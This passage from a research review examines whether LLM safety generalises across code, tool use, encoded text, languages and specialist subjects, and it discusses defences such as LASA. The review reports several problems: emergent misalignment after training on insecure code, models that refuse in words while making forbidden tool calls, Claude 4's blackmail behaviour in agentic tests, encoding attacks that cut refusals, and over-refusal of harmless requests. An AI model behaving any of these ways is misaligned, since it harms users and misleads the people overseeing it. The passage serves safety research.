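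It is less clear why the models stopped refusing. The researchers trained a new classifier for each version of a model, so the information about harm may have moved to a place where the refusal mechanism no longer picks it up. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests rotated by an average of 54° across the five models. If a later part of the model still responded to the old direction, it would receive only $\cos 54° \approx 0.59$ of the signal, assuming the signal's strength had not changed. The evidence is correlational, and it fits both a weaker signal reaching the refusal mechanism and a broken link between that signal and refusal.

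After training on harmful code, Qwen often began with a refusal and then helped anyway. Of the 32 requests where Qwen had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal, it went on to give harmful content for 22. Scoring refusal by the first token, as several of the multilingual studies do, would have counted all 32 as refusals.

Tian and colleagues also tested a defence. While training a model on the harmful examples, they also trained it to refuse eight fixed harmful requests and to keep its original probabilities for the first word of the reply. Average attack success on malicious code was then 23%, well below even the original 52%. The eight requests came from AdvBench, a general collection that includes some hacking requests, so this isn't a clean test of transfer from conversation to code. Still, training on these few refusals evidently protected the model against far more than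 those eight requests.

### Insecure code can change how a model behaves in conversation

Training on code can also change how a model behaves in conversation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

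According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code for educational purposes caused misalignment in their controls, which suggested that flawed code alone was not enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found otherwise for the educational code. In its tests, 1.75–5.25% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–7.25% after training on the educational version, compared with none from the untouched model. The uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of training overlap heavily, so we can't conclude that the educational version was worse.

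Rates of misaligned answers vary a lot with the training data, model and test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27% of the time after narrow medical training, 35% after financial training and 27% after sports training. All three models came to favour the same set of misaligned answers to a similar degree, even though those answers came from the medical model. This hints at a common cause but doesn't prove that the models share a circuit.

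In a broader set of controls, the OpenAI team found that training on correct code or correct advice caused no misalignment, while training on incorrect advice in each of eight subjects caused more than training on insecure code did. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Emergent misalignment therefore can't simply be the loss of safety training, so it differs from the collapse of refusal that Tian and colleagues studied.

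To find out what the harmful training had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful training, then added or subtracted each one to see whether behaviour changed. Of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one represents a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad code or advice. They limited how strongly they added or subtracted features so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

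Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them close to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So the persona features probably come from pretraining, and narrow training on bad code strengthens something the model also uses in conversation. This is causal evidence that code and conversation share parts inside the model, though it doesn't rule out other routes by which training on one could affect the other.

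### Repairing conversation may leave code-like contexts unrepaired

After training a model on insecure code, the OpenAI team found that further training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the resulting misalignment on their test. Other researchers found that some misalignment remained in other contexts.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the resulting models general questions, with and without an instruction to answer in a code-like format. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

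| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, ordinary chat | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, ordinary chat | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues found that cutting the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data from 90% to 20% hardly reduced its misaligned answers to code-like prompts. They also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. These models could pass the ordinary test and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code.

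The same pattern appears outside code. In one experiment, models were trained on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish. They answered general questions normally but gave some misaligned answers to questions about fishing or the sea. The harmless examples probably teach the model where to behave well without removing what it learned from the harmful ones. These results measure only behaviour, so they don't show whether the persona features are inactive in ordinary chat and become active again in code-like contexts.

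### The same request in chat and with tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools by writing structured commands that other software carries out, such as looking up a patient's record or placing a trade. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chat without tool use. Anthropic concluded that this kind of training had been enough for models used mainly in chat, but not for tests in which Claude acted as an agent. It now thinks this gap was largely responsible for the model's misbehaviour in those tests. A later Anthropic investigation still found concerning behaviour in new simulated settings, despite substantial progress on the company's original blackmail tests.

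Measuring the gap requires matched requests. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools. Fixed rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe. The researchers also computed a refusal direction from the chat requests, and tested what happened when they restored its chat-level activation in the runs with tools:

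| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, among requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |

Part of this gap may come from wording, because the versions with tools explicitly mentioned them. Comparing each refused request with a reworded chat version would show how often rewording alone changes the answer. The low figure for Command R7B is also not very reassuring, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

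Activation along the refusal direction was lower with tools in four of the five models, and lower activation predicted unsafe calls in all five. This suggests that requests trigger refusal more weakly when tools are available, but the direction may not control refusal in some of the models. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, when it should have made them refuse less. Command R7B offers the cleanest test because removing its direction halved refusals while barely affecting harmless answers. Restoring the activation in that model prevented about a third of unsafe calls, mostly by stopping it from calling any tool. Weaker triggering therefore seems to explain only part of the gap in safety between chat and tool use.

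For commercial models, the evidence is purely behavioural. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models in February 2026 and compared their words with their tool calls within the same run:

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral instructions | No forbidden call, safety instructions | Refused in words but made a forbidden call, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% |
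| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% |

Claude led mainly because it avoided tools, making no calls in 74% of runs with neutral instructions. When the six models did use tools, they each avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Most of the scenarios were adversarial, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Cartagena and Teixeira also scored the final message after all the tool calls, so some models may have looked up sensitive data before deciding to refuse. Newer models from these companies may behave differently.

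### Refusal training in text can protect tool use

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides the best evidence that protection can spread. The study gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages and harmful requests that each included a relevant link. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful calls. The tool could only read pages, so a call did no direct harm, but on average across models, 74.5% of the answers that followed such calls were harmful.

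The researchers then trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless answers, none of which involved tools. Harmful calls fell from 70% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 85% to 30% in Hermes-3 and from 90% to 28% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. These three models still made 95–99% of the harmless calls. The other four results were inconclusive because the training also disrupted ordinary tool use. The researchers trained each model only once.

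Nawal and colleagues computed a refusal direction without tools and added it at the point where the model decides whether to call one. Compared with a random direction, it reduced harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33 in Hermes-3 and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The models rank in the same order by the share of harmful calls that the written refusals had removed, which was about 68%, 65% and 28%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this match is what we'd expect if text training protects tool use to the extent that both depend on the same refusal signal. The link isn't universal, since adding the direction in Qwen2.5-7B increased harmful calls by 12 points.

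### Why harm may spread further than protection

Shared parts do not guarantee that protection spreads as well as harm. Suppose a model refuses only when an input sets off a harm signal, with probability $s$, and a shared later stage turns that signal into a refusal, with probability $r$:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = s \times r$$

In this invented example, $s$ is 0.98 in chat and 0.40 with tools.

| State of the shared stage | Refusals in chat | Refusals with tools |
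|---|---|---|
| Before further training ($r = 0.90$) | 88% | 36% |
| After more safety training in chat ($r = 1.00$) | 98% | 40% |
| After harmful training ($r = 0.05$) | 5% | 2% |

Damage to the shared stage ruins refusal everywhere, but strengthening it helps tool use very little because the weak harm signal there limits refusals to 40%. This would explain both the collapse that Tian and colleagues found and the gap between chat and tools. It doesn't explain emergent misalignment, which also appears in models without safety training and seems to depend on persona features.

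However, these experiments don't compare harmful and protective training under the same conditions. The harm that spread furthest came from training on harmful examples alone, while developers mix safety training with a lot of other data. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful conversations, the harm also stayed largely within code-like contexts. And Nawal and colleagues found that training on written refusals reduced harmful tool calls in three of the models they trained. How far a behaviour spreads may therefore depend less on whether it is good or bad than on whether the training data teach the model to behave differently in different contexts. A fair test would train one copy of a model on harmful chats and another on the same amount of protective chats, mix the same other data into both, and measure how far each behaviour carries over to code and tool use.

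## Does safety carry over to encoded text and specialist subjects?

Encoding a request changes only how it is written, whereas moving it from chat to code or tools changes what the model has to produce. A harmful question keeps its meaning in an altered spelling or another alphabet, so if the model stops refusing it, the topic can't be the reason. The model also has to decode the text before it can give a useful or dangerous answer, so researchers can measure comprehension separately from safety.

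### The expected effect of capability

Suppose a model decodes a harmful request with probability $d$ and refuses a decoded one with probability $h$. If it answers all the others, then

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = d\,(1-h)$$

With invented values for three models, the risk rises and then falls:

| Model | Decodes the request ($d$) | Refuses once decoded ($h$) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
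| Weak | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Middling | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| Strong | 98% | 95% | 5% |

In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025), larger versions of Llama 3.1 were less safe than smaller ones on encoded harmful requests, which is some evidence for the rise. Decoding ability has kept improving since then. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode text that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

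The fall at the strong end is harder to document. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) asked models to decode harmless texts and harmful instructions. With the easier encodings, Claude exactly decoded 71% of the harmless texts but 46% of the harmful instructions, while GPT-4o's rate was only 6 percentage points lower for the harmful instructions. Claude apparently recognized some of the harm as it decoded. That ability may not carry over to other forms of text, since Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* that safety training on one altered form of language did not protect against even slightly different forms.

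### Models often read less than they could

Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each received 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, and the same requests in romanized Arabic, romanized Hindi and an altered English spelling. An automated judge sorted the 12,000 answers:

| Ordinary form → rewritten form | Refused | Off topic | Answered on topic | Unusable |
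|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic → romanized Arabic | 93.2% → 25.4% | 1.2% → 64.2% | 5.6% → 5.0% | 0.1% → 5.5% |
| Hindi → romanized Hindi | 92.5% → 31.8% | 1.4% → 57.5% | 5.8% → 8.7% | 0.2% → 2.1% |
| English → altered English | 98.0% → 47.8% | 0.1% → 51.8% | 2.0% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Refusals fell by 50–68 points, but off-topic text replaced most of them. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in only 1.0% of all answers. The highest rate for any one model was 4.5% on rewritten requests and 5.0% on ordinary ones. Counting every non-refusal as compliance would have made this look like a collapse in safety, when the models mostly failed to follow the request. These models therefore look like the weak end of the curve, and the results do not show the dangerous middle.

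The models could often work out what a request meant even when their answers didn't show it. In a separate test, Bin Safi showed them a rewritten request with four similar candidate meanings and measured the probability they gave each answer letter. The models wrote nothing, so refusal could not affect the result. In romanized Arabic, Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning 78.5% of the time, yet it answered or refused only 6% of such requests.

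Guessing would give 25%, so a fairer estimate of how many requests a model understood is

$$\text{understood} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

This gives 71% for Qwen3-4B, still far above the 6% of requests it engaged with. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 42% of the time, which gives 23%, close to the 21% of requests it engaged with. So the gap between what a model can understand and what it acts on is very large in Qwen and almost absent in Llama. Recognizing the right answer among four options is also easier than decoding a text unaided.

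Bin Safi then had five of the models rewrite each request in its ordinary form and answer the rewritten request. Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and request format. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate on romanized Hindi rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% on ordinary Hindi. Refusals tended to rise more where the model decoded more accurately (correlation 0.62), and harmful answers stayed rare.

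This points to an unusual comprehension failure, in which the model can recover the meaning but normally doesn't. But decoding also returns the request to a form that the model already refuses reliably, so the experiment can't separate better comprehension from a change of computation path. A reasoning model might decode a request in its written reasoning without being told to. Bin Safi did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so it is unclear how much reasoning would change the curve.

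### Refusing everything in an unfamiliar format

The models that refused more harmful requests in romanized Arabic also engaged with more harmless ones (correlation 0.96). Bin Safi takes this as a sign that refusal depends on being able to read the text. But refusals count as engagement, so a model that refused everything in romanized Arabic would also fit the pattern. The smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, refused 56% of these harmful requests, while the much larger Gemma-2-9B refused 42%. This is a reason to check how often Gemma-3-1B also refuses harmless ones.

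Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, made that comparison. (They are a different team from the two Zhang teams above.) They gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, in ordinary English and in an encoding that the models could mostly read. Their main measure is the harm gap:

$$\Delta = \text{refusal rate on harmful requests} - \text{refusal rate on harmless requests}$$

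| Model | Ordinary text: harmful / harmless refused | Gap | Encoded text: harmful / harmless refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 82 | 99% / 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 81 | 91% / 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | 79 | 93% / 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 37 | 91% / 63% | 28 |

All four models look very safe on encoded text when tested only with harmful requests, but Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Mistral could not read a second encoding and refused every request in it. A weak model can therefore also fail by refusing everything, which the simple curve does not account for.

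Two tests of encoded text can give very different results for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests in Zhang and colleagues' test but only 46% of Bin Safi's requests in altered English. The tests altered the text in different ways and put different instructions around it. Zhang and colleagues used a standard set of instructions announcing that the text was encoded. When they put those instructions around ordinary text, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests. In Qwen, the same instructions had almost no effect, and the altered characters caused the loss.

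Tülu is useful for studying generalization because its developers published a version from each stage of post-training. Between the first stage, training on examples, and the last, reward training, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in ordinary text and from 20 to 46 points in encoded text. The later training therefore helped about as much in encoded text as in ordinary text, but the original shortfall of about 35 points remained. All of the gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, since refusals of harmful ones fell slightly in both forms. The result shows that a correction for over-refusal can generalize, but it is weaker evidence about protection against harm.

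### Do encoded requests use the same refusal mechanism?

Encoding a request substantially changes which features it activates. Bin Safi used sparse autoencoders to compare the 100 most active features for a request in its ordinary and rewritten forms. The overlap was 0.21–0.54, compared with 0.59–0.77 for two paraphrases in the same script. Changing the script reduced the overlap more than changing the language did. The effect was just as large for harmless requests, so the difference in computation paths is general rather than specific to safety.

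Bin Safi also took the refusal direction from ordinary text and removed it while models processed rewritten requests that they had refused:

| Model | Form | Requests tested | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Romanized Arabic | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Romanized Arabic | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Romanized Arabic | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Altered English | 41 | 29% |
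| Llama-3.2-3B | Altered English | 46 | 0% |

Removing a random direction had no effect in any of the five cases. Refusals in romanized Arabic therefore depend at least partly on the ordinary mechanism, while refusals in altered English also seem to depend on something else. The Llama result is weaker than it looks, because removing the English direction reversed only 22–30% of that model's refusals in ordinary English.

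Bin Safi proposes that models use the ordinary mechanism for text they read poorly and another one for text they read well. Gemma-3-27B doesn't fully fit this explanation. It engaged with 88% of harmful requests in romanized Arabic, about as many as the other two models did in altered English, yet removing the direction still reversed nearly half of its refusals. The kind of alteration may matter as much as how well the model reads the text.

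### Text and images

The harm in a request can also come from an image. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* compared requests whose harm came mainly from the text with requests whose harm came mainly from the image. In a Qwen model, the two kinds shared about 70–80% of their safety neurons within a language. The overlap between languages was lower, ranging from about 30–40% between Chinese and European languages to 55–60% among French, Spanish and German.

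Switching off the safety neurons raised attack success from 20% to 58% when the harm was in the text and from 31% to 51% when it was in the image. Switching off random neurons did not have this effect. Safety tuning on text risks also cut attack success on image risks by 45%, and tuning on image risks cut attack success on text risks by 60%.

In this model, the safety neurons seem to overlap less between languages than between text and images. But the comparison is biased toward that result, because the text and image requests both combined a picture with text in the same language. Some of the shared neurons may respond to that common format.

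### Specialist subjects can go wrong in three ways

Specialist requests differ from ordinary ones in topic as well as wording, so they are a less controlled test than encoded requests. A model may help with something dangerous, give bad advice on a legitimate question, or refuse a legitimate expert. A refusal rate alone can't measure all three failures. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) therefore scores medical answers separately for unsafe content, actionable harm, the adequacy of refusals and safe helpfulness.

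**Failure to refuse.** The most detailed figures are for biology. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models 398 requests that the researchers considered too risky to answer for the general public. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Nearly all the models rarely refused requests on one theme, which the researchers did not disclose, and most models answered every request on it.

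*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% of harmful chemistry requests, while most of the other models were willing to help. The models are now old, but the result shows that a small model can refuse more reliably than larger ones. *SoSBench* (2025) also found inadequate safety when it tested 26 models on six sciences.

**Wrong or dangerous advice.** Models may not refuse when the danger comes from false information. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence, which often misled them. An automated judge found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers. Refusal training may be the wrong remedy here, because a patient who asks a reasonable question needs a correct answer.

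*TRIDENT* (2025) compared models' answers with professional codes in finance, medicine and law, and found that specialized models were not reliably safer than general ones and were sometimes less safe. Yet *MedRiskEval* (2025) found that small medical models kept the refusal behaviour of the model they came from, refusing nearly all unsafe requests in a general test. Apparently, a model can go through specialist training and still refuse obviously harmful requests without learning the profession's own rules. The evidence for law and finance is thinner than for biology.

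Some models refuse many harmless requests. Most models in the biology study answered more than 98% of 144 harmless requests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the requests it wrongly refused were close to risky topics, such as general questions about virology. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for care robots and found that they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

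Models that refuse harmful requests more reliably don't always refuse more harmless ones. In the robot study, the rates of complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones were almost uncorrelated, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found the same for 21 models on general requests. But in the biology results, the models that refused risky requests most reliably also refused harmless ones most often. Recognizing harm is probably harder where dangerous and legitimate research use the same methods and vocabulary.

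### A separate path, missing expertise or deliberate policy?

Policy clearly explains part of the variation. Anthropic applies its strongest biological safeguards to its most capable models, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the risky biology requests. Companies also change their safeguards after release. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models within weeks:

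| Model | Risky requests refused, May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In the May run, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model, but in July nearly all of its refusals did. We can therefore infer almost nothing from its better July score about whether refusal extends to the parts of the model that handle biology.

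Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found similar signs of policy in protein design. They kept the task the same and changed only the target protein, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism or toxin. Refusal rates for the 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) had the same coded reason, which suggests a standard response rather than a judgement about each request. Grok 4.20 best separated the harmless targets from the riskiest, with refusal rates 79 percentage points apart. This gap is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because someone may study a toxin to block it.

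Missing expertise is another likely cause. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 research tasks based on published work and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. Agents refused 7–74% of the legitimate tasks and 1–62% of the hazardous ones, and most configurations refused the legitimate tasks more often. GPT-5.5's external filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to words such as "pathogen". When asked to judge the risk instead of doing the task, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught slightly more of the hidden hazards (14.5–19.6%, compared with 13%), but blocked requests left few cases to compare.

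Experts themselves find overall harm hard to judge. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, had three doctoral researchers rate answers to 173 risky scientific questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.57 for overall harm, 0.81 for how workable the instructions were and 0.77 for how much danger the answer added to public knowledge. Safety training that relies on one overall label may therefore teach an inconsistent boundary. Li and colleagues instead combine separate ratings:

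$$S = H \times R \times \frac{E+N}{8}$$

Here $H$ is the severity of the question from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. $E$ and $N$ are the answer's workability and added danger, each rated from 1 to 4. An answer with $H=4$, $E=3$ and $N=2$ scores 2.5, and a refusal scores zero. Across 12 subjects, agents built for research scored 32.3% higher on average than ordinary models. They refused less and gave more workable answers, so expertise can increase the danger if models don't also get better at recognizing harm.

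There is almost no evidence about a separate internal path. Earlier routing studies found experts that favour medicine or mathematics, but they measured capability. None of the specialist evaluations above compared refusal signals inside a model. The closest internal evidence comes from Codestral-Mamba-7B, a non-transformer code model with little safety training. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the model's activations, but strengthening the refusal direction never made the model refuse while its text remained coherent. The likely cause is that the model learned little refusal on any path.

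Researchers could test for a specialist path by writing the same harmful request in everyday and technical language, checking that an open model understands both, and comparing its internal harm signals. If the technical version produced an equally strong signal but fewer refusals, a missing connection between the signal and refusal would become more plausible. Repeating the test in other languages would be harder, because the Frontier Model Forum notes that people who write and grade such tests need subject expertise and native fluency.

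## Which training methods spread safety across languages and domains?

Developers can try to make safety training carry over to more languages and domains by using more varied data, training at a particular layer, training only selected neurons, or teaching the reasons for safe behaviour. Any of these may fix only the cases in the training data, so the most informative tests use languages and situations that the training left out. They also check that the model hasn't started refusing harmless requests.

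### Translated training data

The most direct remedy is to translate safety examples into more languages. Zhang and colleagues, the team that looked for shared safety neurons, tested how much this adds. They trained the same neurons in each model to refuse harmful requests, once with English examples only and once with translations as well. The table shows attack success averaged over the languages they tested:

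| Model and test set | Before training | English examples only | English and translated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 42.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

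Training on English examples alone made Llama much safer, barely changed Qwen and made Gemma much less safe. It is unclear why training on refusals would make any model more compliant. Adding translations improved safety in all six cases, but the translated set probably also contained several times as many examples, so some of the benefit may come from having more examples.

Wu and Brandao had less success with English and Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to make their small models safer in Italian, and some models got worse. Adding Italian examples didn't reliably fix this and repeatedly did worse than the other remedies they tried. Changing the instructions in the prompt was generally effective and required no training.

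Reasoning models raise a further question, because their safety examples often include written reasoning as well as an answer. In a five-week project for the training organisation BlueDot, Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, tested whether that reasoning needs translating too. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and normally reasoned in the user's language. The training data came from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with reasoning based on written policies. The table shows the average share of safe answers in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi:

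| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated questions, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated questions and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Translating the questions accounts for most of the improvement over English-only training (14.5 and 7.8 points). Al Sahili concludes that translating the reasoning matters, but it added only 2.1 and 1.0 points, and differences that small could easily be noise in a study of one small model with an automated judge.

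The model trained on translated reasoning often did better in English too. Al Sahili suggests that it learned a more general safety procedure. But if the multilingual runs combined all five languages, the model also saw up to five times as many examples, which could explain the improvement. The experiment can't show whether translated training helps in new languages, because the translated data covered all five test languages.

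In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with six standard methods on English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in those three languages and seven others. Safety carried over well to some of the new languages. With one method, KTO, attack success in Llama-3.1-8B on a translated version of HarmBench fell from 27% to 2% in Thai and from 21% to 3% in Arabic, but only from 58% to 25% in Swahili. Training in a few languages can therefore protect many others, but the protection is weaker in some of the languages where attacks succeeded most often before the training.

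### Training at the layer where meaning dominates

Yang and colleagues designed LASA (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment) for these difficult languages. It first identifies the layer where a request's meaning most strongly affects the hidden state, relative to the effect of its language.

To find this layer, they ran the same requests through the model in several languages and grouped the hidden states in two ways. One grouping put all the requests in a given language together. The other put all the translations of a given request together. They used the silhouette score to measure how clearly each grouping separated the hidden states, then chose the layer with the largest difference:

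$$l^* = \arg\max_l \left[S_{\text{meaning}}(l) - S_{\text{language}}(l)\right]$$

Suppose the scores for meaning and language are 0.05 and 0.40 in an early layer, 0.30 and 0.10 in a middle layer, and 0.10 and 0.35 in a late layer. Subtracting the language score from the meaning score gives −0.35, 0.20 and −0.25, so the method chooses the middle layer. In real models it chose layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In all seven models tested, the chosen layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through. This fits the routing studies, which found that languages differ least in the middle layers.

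Next, Yang and colleagues froze the model and trained a small classifier to label requests as harmful or harmless from the model's hidden states at the chosen layer. When the classifier flags a request, LASA inserts a short written note that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Harmless requests get no note. Finally, the team trained the model to respond appropriately with these notes in place.

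Neither the classifier nor the model saw any Swahili or Bengali safety data. The table compares attack success after LASA with the range for the six standard methods, all with the same three training languages:

| Model and test set | Language | Before training | Six other methods | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | Swahili | 56% | 44–57% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | Bengali | 27% | 11–19% | 5% |
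| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | Swahili | 86% | 56–79% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | Bengali | 52% | 14–38% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | Swahili | 46% | 19–38% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | Bengali | 39% | 9–17% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | Swahili | 58% | 23–45% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | Bengali | 65% | 15–31% | 17% |

LASA had its largest advantage with Qwen in Swahili, where it removed about three-quarters of the unsafe answers on MultiJail and the standard methods barely helped. Its advantage was smaller elsewhere, and the best standard method did slightly better than LASA in both models on the Bengali version of HarmBench. Judging by the percentages, each language had about 100 test requests, so a difference of two points means little.

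The judge is a bigger concern for Swahili. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 200 of Llama's answers and found that GPT-4o was 96.5% accurate overall but only 80% accurate in Swahili, apparently 16 of 20 answers. Errors at that rate could change the Swahili figures considerably, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13% and 44% unless GPT-4o also judges LASA's answers differently from the other models' answers.

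### Does the choice of layer matter?

Yang and colleagues repeated the training on Llama with the classifier at two layers near the input or two near the output. Attack success rose as the classifier moved away from the middle. It averaged 2.8% at the chosen layer and 8.0% at the final one across both test sets and all ten languages. The final-layer result is worse than the 4.4% for KTO, which uses no classifier, so a badly placed classifier can cancel out the benefit.

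This is good evidence that the middle of the model works better than either end. It is weaker evidence for the silhouette rule, because Yang and colleagues didn't compare the chosen layer with its neighbours. A developer might do just as well by picking any layer near the middle.

The method for the final training step mattered less. When Yang and colleagues replaced KTO with ordinary training on examples or another preference method, average attack success stayed between 2.8% and 4.0% in Llama and between 3.2% and 4.1% in Qwen. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the classifier and its note.

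### The model still has to understand the language

A classifier in the middle layers can only use what the model has understood. Yang and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy in Swahili with the model's score on a Swahili version of MMLU, a general knowledge test, for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The results closely followed a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

$$A_{\text{safety}} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b\,A_{\text{knowledge}}}\right)$$

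The classifier improves a lot as a model's Swahili goes from poor to reasonably good, and little after that. A curve with this shape fits the data very closely ($R^2 = 0.988$), which is not surprising because it has three adjustable constants and the study lists only six Qwen2.5 models. Larger models are also better at many other things, so this correlation can't show that Swahili ability is the cause.

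The results still help narrow down why models comply in Swahili. Comprehension failure can't be the main explanation for Qwen2.5-7B's 56% attack success rate on MultiJail, because for most of those requests the middle layers evidently contained enough information for a classifier trained on other languages to recognize the harm. The model usually did not refuse even when this information was present.

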